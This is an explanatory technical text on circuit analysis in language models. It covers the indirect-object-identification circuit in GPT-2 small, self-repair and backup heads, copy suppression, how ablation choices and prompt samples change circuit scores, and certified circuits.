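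Some of the heads that took over were S-Inhibition heads. Of the others, the researchers kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. They report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

Of the eight backup name movers, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends mainly to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". They make up almost a third of the circuit but contribute little while the name movers are intact. They are included mainly because they contribute more when an experimenter removes the name movers.

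Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, but ablating the backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects. Wang and colleagues guessed that models develop backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. However, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) find that most of the heads they could test already work against the name movers in the intact model.

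### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backups showed that a search can miss heads that matter, so Wang and colleagues defined three tests for the circuit as a whole. Researchers still use them, for example in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). In the formulas, m is again the mean logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. C \ K is the circuit without a set of heads K, and M \ K is the model without those heads.

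Faithfulness: |m(M) − m(C)| should be small.

Completeness: |m(C \ K) − m(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

A circuit C is minimal if every head v in it has some set K of other heads in C for which |m(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − m(C \ K)| is large.

The circuit scores 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87% of the model's score. This faithfulness result depends on mean ablation of whole heads. Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later measured 50% with a stricter test that resamples activations along individual paths.

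The toy model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one of them works and 0 when neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure 3 for both C₁ and the model, which is perfect faithfulness. The completeness test reveals the omission when K is the whole of C₁. The proposed circuit then has nothing left and scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 3.

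The toy model also shows why minimality needs a set K. The complete circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, but removing one head from C₁ has no effect as long as C₂ works, so every head looks superfluous when tested alone. If the researcher first removes C₂ as the set K, removing a head from C₁ lowers the score from 3 to 0. The same redundancy makes such circuits hard to find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that searches based on noising don't fully recover components joined by OR.

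Checking completeness for every K is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose sets in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed each class of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search that built up K one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness score. At each step, the search considered ten randomly chosen heads and added the one that gave the highest score. They ran the search ten times and kept the five highest-scoring sets it found.

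The random sets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's whole logit difference, so for these sets the circuit is a poor guide to what the model does. One set consists of two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous token head (2.2). The sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacks.

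The circuit is incomplete by this definition, which requires a small gap for every K. The favourable results are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because ten random sets are a tiny sample and removing a class can only reveal a missing part that substitutes for that class. But the greedy search looks for the worst case, so its result doesn't show how often a large gap occurs.

On minimality the circuit did better. For most heads, a suitable K was the rest of the head's own class. These are four of the results:

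| Head v | Heads already removed (K) | Logit difference before removing v | After | Change, as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate token) | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 (S-Inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 (backup name mover) | all other name movers, including negative and backup ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

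Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value. This test is much easier to pass than completeness, because a head needs only one favourable K, which the researchers could choose. A head also passes whether removing it lowers or raises the score. The circuit's logit difference rose when head 9.6 was removed after the other two name movers, although 9.6 is supposed to help produce the answer.

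To check whether the tests could distinguish a good circuit from a worse one, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one of 13 heads. The naive circuit contains the name movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, but no negative or backup name movers. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as their circuit, which has twice as many heads.

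Faithfulness alone would have favoured the naive circuit. One reason may be that the effects of omitting different heads cancel out. Leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference. In the larger circuit, removing head 10.7 after head 11.10 raised it from 3.13 to 4.07. Leaving out heads that help with the task lowers it, so a circuit that lacks both kinds can come close to the model's value by accident.

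The full circuit was more complete than the naive one when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. After these removals, the model did much better than what was left of the naive circuit, because it had other heads to fall back on. But the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits. The 13 additional heads therefore account for much of the redundancy that appears when a class is removed, but the full circuit is still incomplete in the worst cases. Gong and colleagues looked for missing heads by measuring which ones become more important after the name movers are removed. Adding the heads they found to an incomplete version of the circuit lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

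### Prompts that repeat the indirect object

If the model identifies the subject by its repetition, it should make mistakes when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that fits any context, such as "Mary had a good day", after the prompt introduces John and Mary and before John gives something away. The right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice. In the control prompts, the same sentences mentioned John instead.

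| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Added sentence with the subject | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Added sentence with the indirect object | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

When the indirect object was repeated, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one about 33 times as often as on ordinary prompts, and the control rules out the added length as the cause. This supports, without any patching, the claim that the model relies on repetition.

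This evidence supports the exact algorithm less well. A model that only removed repeated names would have no name left to output on these prompts, and so no reason to prefer either one. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on 76.6% of the prompts, so it must use some other information as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand this behavior. The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", a pattern that cannot occur in the prompts used to find the circuit. The researchers also concede that, with enough effort, someone could have thought of such simple prompts without knowing the circuit. These measurements on the full model don't show whether the 26 heads on their own make the same mistakes as the model.

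### What the original study left unchecked

The circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because the IOI task requires moving information between positions, and only heads do that. They left all MLPs running when they tested the circuit, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads and all 12 MLP layers together.

Those layers do affect the model's output. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP layer did little harm, but ablating all the MLP layers after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs for future work, along with that of the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each component.

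They also list checks of individual heads that they lacked time to run. For the duplicate token heads, they would have checked whether the weights that determine attention match a token with an earlier copy of itself, and whether the OV matrix copies information about position. For the induction heads, they tested attention patterns on random tokens but would also have tested the mechanism in the weights. They did test the name movers' weights, using the copy score, so the last step of the algorithm has firmer support than the detection of the repeated name.

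The study also doesn't explain how the S-Inhibition heads come to attend to S2 rather than to other words in the prompt. It shows what these heads pass on once they attend to S2, and it identifies some earlier heads that influence their keys.

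## Removing the circuit and the model's compensation

In a necessity test, researchers remove all or part of the circuit and check whether the behaviour disappears. Even if the behaviour survives, the intact model often does use the removed part. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, its logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

### AND and OR

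Heimersheim and Nanda explain the problem with two imaginary circuits. In both, a component C reads from A and B, and only C is connected to the output. C needs the right signal from both A and B in the AND circuit, but from only one of them in the OR circuit. The table uses 1 for a component's clean value and 0 for its counterfactual value.

| Experiment | A | B | Output of AND circuit | Output of OR circuit |
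|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Patching B instead of A gives the same outputs. In the AND circuit, noising A breaks the behaviour but denoising A doesn't restore it, so only noising finds A and B. In the OR circuit, only denoising finds them. A necessity test is a noising experiment, so removing one part at a time can miss every redundant part.

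AND circuits can arise when one component depends on an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. With random words as the counterfactual, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron does, because the neuron's clean value already reflects both words. Denoising can therefore restore the prediction without identifying the earlier components that produced the restored value.

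An automatic search that removes one edge at a time can drop one of two redundant edges but must then keep the other. Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in the prompts can determine which edges the search keeps.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss. For cubic functions of several patched sites, with affine (linear plus a constant) connections between the sites, this method cannot detect 30.0% of the function class's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These percentages equal the share of terms in a cubic polynomial that involve more than one variable (3 of 10 with two variables and 40 of 56 with five).

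### Self-repair step by step

In a real model, each component adds some amount to a logit rather than switching it on or off. A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all later components respond. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, they held the attention heads fixed but let the MLPs respond. The studies below hold both fixed.

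Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In their example, it arises as follows:

1. A head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit.
2. The experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which adds about 0. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5.
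3. Later components receive a different input, and some of them change their own outputs.
4. The logit falls by only 0.2.

self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The drop of 0.2 measures the loss that remains after later components compensate for the missing head, not the 0.5 the head contributed in the intact model. If those components had made up the full 0.5, the head would have appeared to contribute nothing.

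Later components can compensate for a head's removal by taking over its function or by no longer opposing it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1.0. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

### How much the model repairs

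McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared the ablation's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token.

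"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller total effect than direct effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less.

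Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs that lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation, while attention layers played a larger part after ablations in early layers. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it, although dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

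Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads instead of whole layers, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested several models, often on a million tokens, and examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

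Some of this repair requires no change in any other head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

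Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 (invented numbers). The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% and treat the average as only a rough indication. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the total repair, and they give no comparable average for the repair by other heads. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in their experiments, but they replaced a signal with its opposite rather than removing it, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream.

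MLP neurons supply another part of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most for one late head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differ between prompts, so there is no fixed list of backup neurons to remove. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

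### From hedging to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's logit to hedge against mistakes. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general pattern, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

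They found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is one of the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 95.7%, a query that represents a prediction of the token matches that token better than any other.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From its output at each of those tokens, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. It was 23.1% of the divergence they measured after ablating the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression explains 76.9% of that effect. We can't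 predict from this figure exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

This finding completes the first account by identifying copy suppression as the mechanism by which the head acts, with hedging as a possible benefit. Removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits with hedging. McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a side effect, and that such heads may form because early layers copy too readily. The name "negative name mover" wrongly suggests that the head's job concerns names.

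Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair on the IOI task. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation among later heads. The backup name movers respond in the opposite way, attending more to a name once the name movers are no longer there to predict it.

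The two groups also seem to respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output, removed the direction that raises the right name's logit, and passed the result to later heads. Most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must use other information in that output. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar difference in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another, the backup response grew and copy suppression almost vanished. Removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution from only the inputs of selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response.

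### Do backup components switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits until another one fails. An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of a signal gradually, from its clean value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to its value on a prompt with the opposite answer (λ = −1). A component that switches on should stay flat and then rise, whereas one that always responds in proportion should follow a line:

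contribution = a + γλ

When γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens. Its contribution in the intact model is a + γ, which can be close to zero even if the component responds strongly.

The researchers had four models judge whether statements were true, and changed the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

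This is evidence against a sudden switch, at least for those components. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too, and that they studied only one task in the larger models. Their rule describes how a component responds but not why the model has such components. Rushing and Nanda offer a tentative explanation in which each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream, so any of several heads can do the remaining work. In support, they found that the backup name movers began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. As evidence against the idea, they mention that previous token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

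### Activations outside the normal range

Some compensation may be a side effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation contributes to it, after first assuming that models repair themselves in order to keep working. Ablation can also create combinations of activations that no text would produce, and training does not guarantee how the model will respond to them.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can produce activations unlike the network's natural ones, even when every patched number comes from a real input. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside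 the circle. Grant and colleagues also tested three common interventions on real models, including subspace patching, and all three produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

Such a difference is harmless for many claims if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues built a toy network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is above zero. They then added the average difference between the two classes to inputs from class B, which should move them into class A.

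| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the expected answer, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Someone who looked only at the output would think the patch had confirmed how the network recognises class A. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the expected answer in one context and a wrong one in another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how much patched activations differ from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

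*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates part of this check. It records each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from their mean, which is scaled by their spread, exceeds 2. If the patch also has at least 10% of the effect being explained, the library marks it as a possible false result. The distance threshold needs calibration because typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a typical point is about 28 from the mean. A large distance is only a warning, since the patch may still act through the model's usual pathways.

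### Direct effects and joint removal

Researchers can detect much of the compensation by measuring a component's direct and total effects separately.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| large | large | the component writes the answer and later ones compensate little |
| large | small | later components compensate, or were cancelling its output |
| small | large | the component acts through later ones |
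| small | small | the component is idle on these prompts, or its indirect role has a backup |

This method misses the case in the last row. A head that only helps later heads find the right name has almost no direct effect, so comparing its direct and total effects can't show that another head has replaced it.

Removing the component together with its suspected backups can reveal compensation. If the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, the parts were compensating for each other, as in the OR circuit. Gong and colleagues found this for the name movers and their backups. If the joint effect is smaller than the sum, the parts may depend on each other, as in the AND circuit, where removing either one already causes the full effect.

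*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies this design to induction heads. The researchers removed the five strongest induction heads in each model, then the rest of their group, then the whole group, and compared each result with that of removing matched random heads. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effects of removing the five heads and the rest of the group separately added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large showed the most compensation, which suggests that induction heads have backups in some models.

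Researchers can separate the effect of normalisation by holding its scaling factor at the value from the intact run. Rushing and Nanda recommend this, along with path patching and avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its normal state. Removing several heads together works against that aim, because each additional ablation can move the residual stream further from anything the model produces on real text.

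## Repeating the measurement with other ablations and other samples

Wang and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's 87% score using one method of ablating the rest of the model and one set of prompts. If the score describes the circuit itself, other reasonable measurements should give a similar number, and a search on other prompts from the same templates should find a similar circuit.

### Six choices in every ablation

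Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test as a combination of six choices. The last column shows what Wang and colleagues chose when they measured the 87%.

| Choice | Options | IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | heads |
| What to ablate | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zeros, mean, resample, random noise | mean |
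| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies | specified |
| Direction | noising a clean run, or denoising a counterfactual run | noising |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside |

They compared seven earlier studies, including the IOI one, and no two had made the same six choices.

Two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient let information take different paths to the output, although they sound equivalent. The first puts counterfactual activations into every edge outside the circuit during a clean run, so information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. The second puts clean activations into the circuit during a counterfactual run, so the information can also leave the circuit and reach the output through other components.

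### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's heads, including connections outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. With edge ablation and specified token positions, the combination that best matches the hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the connections it leaves out probably include some that reduce the logit difference.

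Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the score. Across all the combinations, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that some of these scores would have given the original researchers much less confidence in their circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

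The score also depends on the details of mean ablation. It rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged, and the original test used only around seven per template. An average over a few prompts may still contain traces of particular names that could push the model towards particular answers. The score was consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts, so it also depends on the mix of the two.

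### Two ways to average

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. An experimenter could instead calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. The two methods can give considerably different results, as an invented example with two prompts shows.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
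|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%, but the average of the ratios is 137.5%. The same circuit therefore looks slightly too weak by the first measure and much too strong by the second. On the IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores when they averaged percentages.

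Each method has a weakness. The ratio of averages gives most weight to prompts on which the model has a large logit difference. The average of ratios can depend on a few prompts on which the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found several prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

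The extreme scores come partly from dividing by small numbers, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also span as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average because scores that are too high on some prompts offset scores that are too low on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### A true circuit that changes with the ablation

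Miller and colleagues used two tiny transformers made with Tracr to find out whether these disagreements matter. Tracr compiles a program into a model's weights, so the correct computation is known. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

One edge in this model leads from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get the positions of the tokens. These positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation replaces the position information with an identical copy and the model still works. Zero ablation erases the position information and the model fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, even though the program, the weights and the prompts are the same.

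Conmy and colleagues had used these models to evaluate three automatic search methods. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation and made all three methods score edges. Every method then recovered both circuits perfectly, so the earlier failures came from a mismatch between two definitions of the task.

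They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit. In their words, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." In the IOI task, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over prompts from the same template supplies the context that calls for a name, so the circuit only has to include what the model uses to choose between the names.

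### A refutation or a more precise claim

Many of these results arguably show that claims about circuits need to be precise. If two ablations test different things, a circuit can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction. The claim that 26 heads recover 87% of the logit difference when the other heads are set to their average values is still true if the same 26 do worse when the others are given resampled values. But it is narrower than the claim that these heads perform the IOI task.

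Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. It did far better under mean ablation than under resample ablation, where it scored 0%. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance among three sports. Resampling instead inserts activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport. These favour a specific wrong answer, so the circuit must overcome a misleading signal rather than just a missing one. The 0% doesn't refute the researchers who proposed the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

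This defence doesn't cover claims that specify edges and positions, because such claims also determine how they should be tested. When tested that way, the IOI circuit scores higher than the full model. The docstring circuit's discoverers also specified edges and token positions, but they tested whole nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues kept only the specified positions, the scores dropped, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions. The defence also doesn't cover the number of prompts in an average, which isn't part of any theory of the task, so a score that depends on that number is uncertain.

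Newer studies have found equally large differences. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation to find small circuits in models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. Circuits in the original models were similarly sensitive to the change of ablation when they left out a comparable share of the edges. The circuits that stayed accurate under a different ablation generally kept most of the model, which suggests that the choice of ablation matters more for smaller circuits.

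Changing the ablation can also make an apparent finding disappear. Under resample ablation, the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues had a small advantage on prompts whose tokens were about as common as those in the prompts used to find them. The advantage was statistically significant in every model, which could suggest that the circuits were specialised. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. Zero ablation also removed the advantage, but this is weaker evidence because it left the circuits in the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare.

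Mean ablation also weakens the study's other main result. The core shared by most of the circuits had recovered nearly all of their performance when resampled activations filled in the rest of the model, but with mean ablation its accuracy was at most 0.005 in the models with 410 million or more parameters. The core is therefore sufficient only when the rest of the model is filled in by resampling.

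Some results survive a change of ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of likely backup heads using zeros, means, resampled values and random values with the same mean and spread as replacements. A ranking scores 1 if it places every known backup head above every other head, and a random ranking would score 0.5. Theirs scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for ablating heads one at a time. This is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on a particular replacement value, but it doesn't show how faithful a circuit of those heads would be. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means.

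### Searching again with other prompts

The discovered circuit can also change when the prompts change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an estimate of a population's average height, and ask how much it varies between samples.

They mostly used EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Patching every edge separately requires tens of thousands of runs per prompt in GPT-2 small. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations by the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly. EAP-IG makes this estimate more accurate by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and counterfactual prompts. The search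 then averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

Méloux and colleagues measured the variation with the bootstrap. They drew 100 new prompt sets from the original one, allowing the same prompt to occur more than once, and searched for a circuit using each set. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The table gives the average index and how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

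| Task | Model | Jaccard index | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |

The average over all models and tasks was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 with at least 100 resampled sets. By this standard the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small are not stable.

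Interpreting the index requires knowing the circuit's size and performance. The perfect score for subject–verb agreement comes from circuits with a single edge. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits had only about seven edges, and their predictions differed from the model's on two thirds of the prompts. Few people would accept such a circuit as an explanation even if every search returned it, so its instability is weak evidence that better circuits would be unstable.

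Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge exactly on the IOI and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half of its average. Averaging over 100 prompts would leave an uncertainty of about 5%, which matters little for an edge with a large effect but can affect whether a borderline edge enters the circuit. With the plain gradient estimate, the variation often exceeded the average.

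New prompts from the same generator and paraphrased prompts both gave more similar circuits, with average indices of 0.79 and 0.80. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. However, these circuits were also much more accurate. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with the model on about 15% of prompts rather than 66%, so the conditions probably differed in more than the choice of prompts.

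The settings of the search can matter more than the sample. For the greater-than task in instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, seven combinations of settings produced circuits with 10 to 33 edges. Two of these circuits each shared less than 10% of their combined edges with the most typical circuit, yet all three disagreed with the model about equally often. Results for the IOI task in GPT-2 small were less sensitive to the settings. EAP-IG found the same 20 edges whether it combined scores by sum or median, and whether it used counterfactual or mean activations. A variant that averages gradients between activations instead of inputs found only five edges, almost none of which were among those 20.

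Across 330 greater-than circuits found in GPT-2 small with different settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at all, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The searches usually included the same small core and always left out most of the model, but the other edges varied. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts all edges equally and could hide a stable core. A low index also doesn't show that two circuits compute different things, as the copying circuits in Pythia illustrate.

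### Keeping only the edges that stay

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use resampling to build a circuit with a guarantee. Any search method will do. The procedure has four steps:

1. Delete each prompt from the set at random, with a fixed probability.
2. Search for a circuit using the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge is included.
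4. Keep an edge if it is almost always included and reject it if it is almost always excluded. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

Each run of the IOI experiment started with 100 prompts and deleted each one with probability 95%, leaving five on average. The experiment required 90% agreement. Changing, adding or removing up to nine of the 100 prompts is guaranteed not to reverse a decision.

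The reason is that most runs never see the changed prompts. If someone changes nine prompts, the probability that a run has deleted all nine is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Those runs give the same circuit as before. At worst, an edge that appeared in 90% of runs disappears from the other 37% and still appears in 53%, which is a majority. With ten changes it could fall just below half. In general, the number of changes allowed is

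r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

where τ is the required agreement and p is the probability of deletion. Because the researchers estimate the agreement from a finite number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues say the circuit is guaranteed to stay unchanged, but they prove only that the majority decision for each edge stays the same. An edge that falls from 90% to 53% keeps its majority but no longer passes the 90% threshold. Repeating the whole procedure on the edited prompts could therefore produce a smaller circuit.

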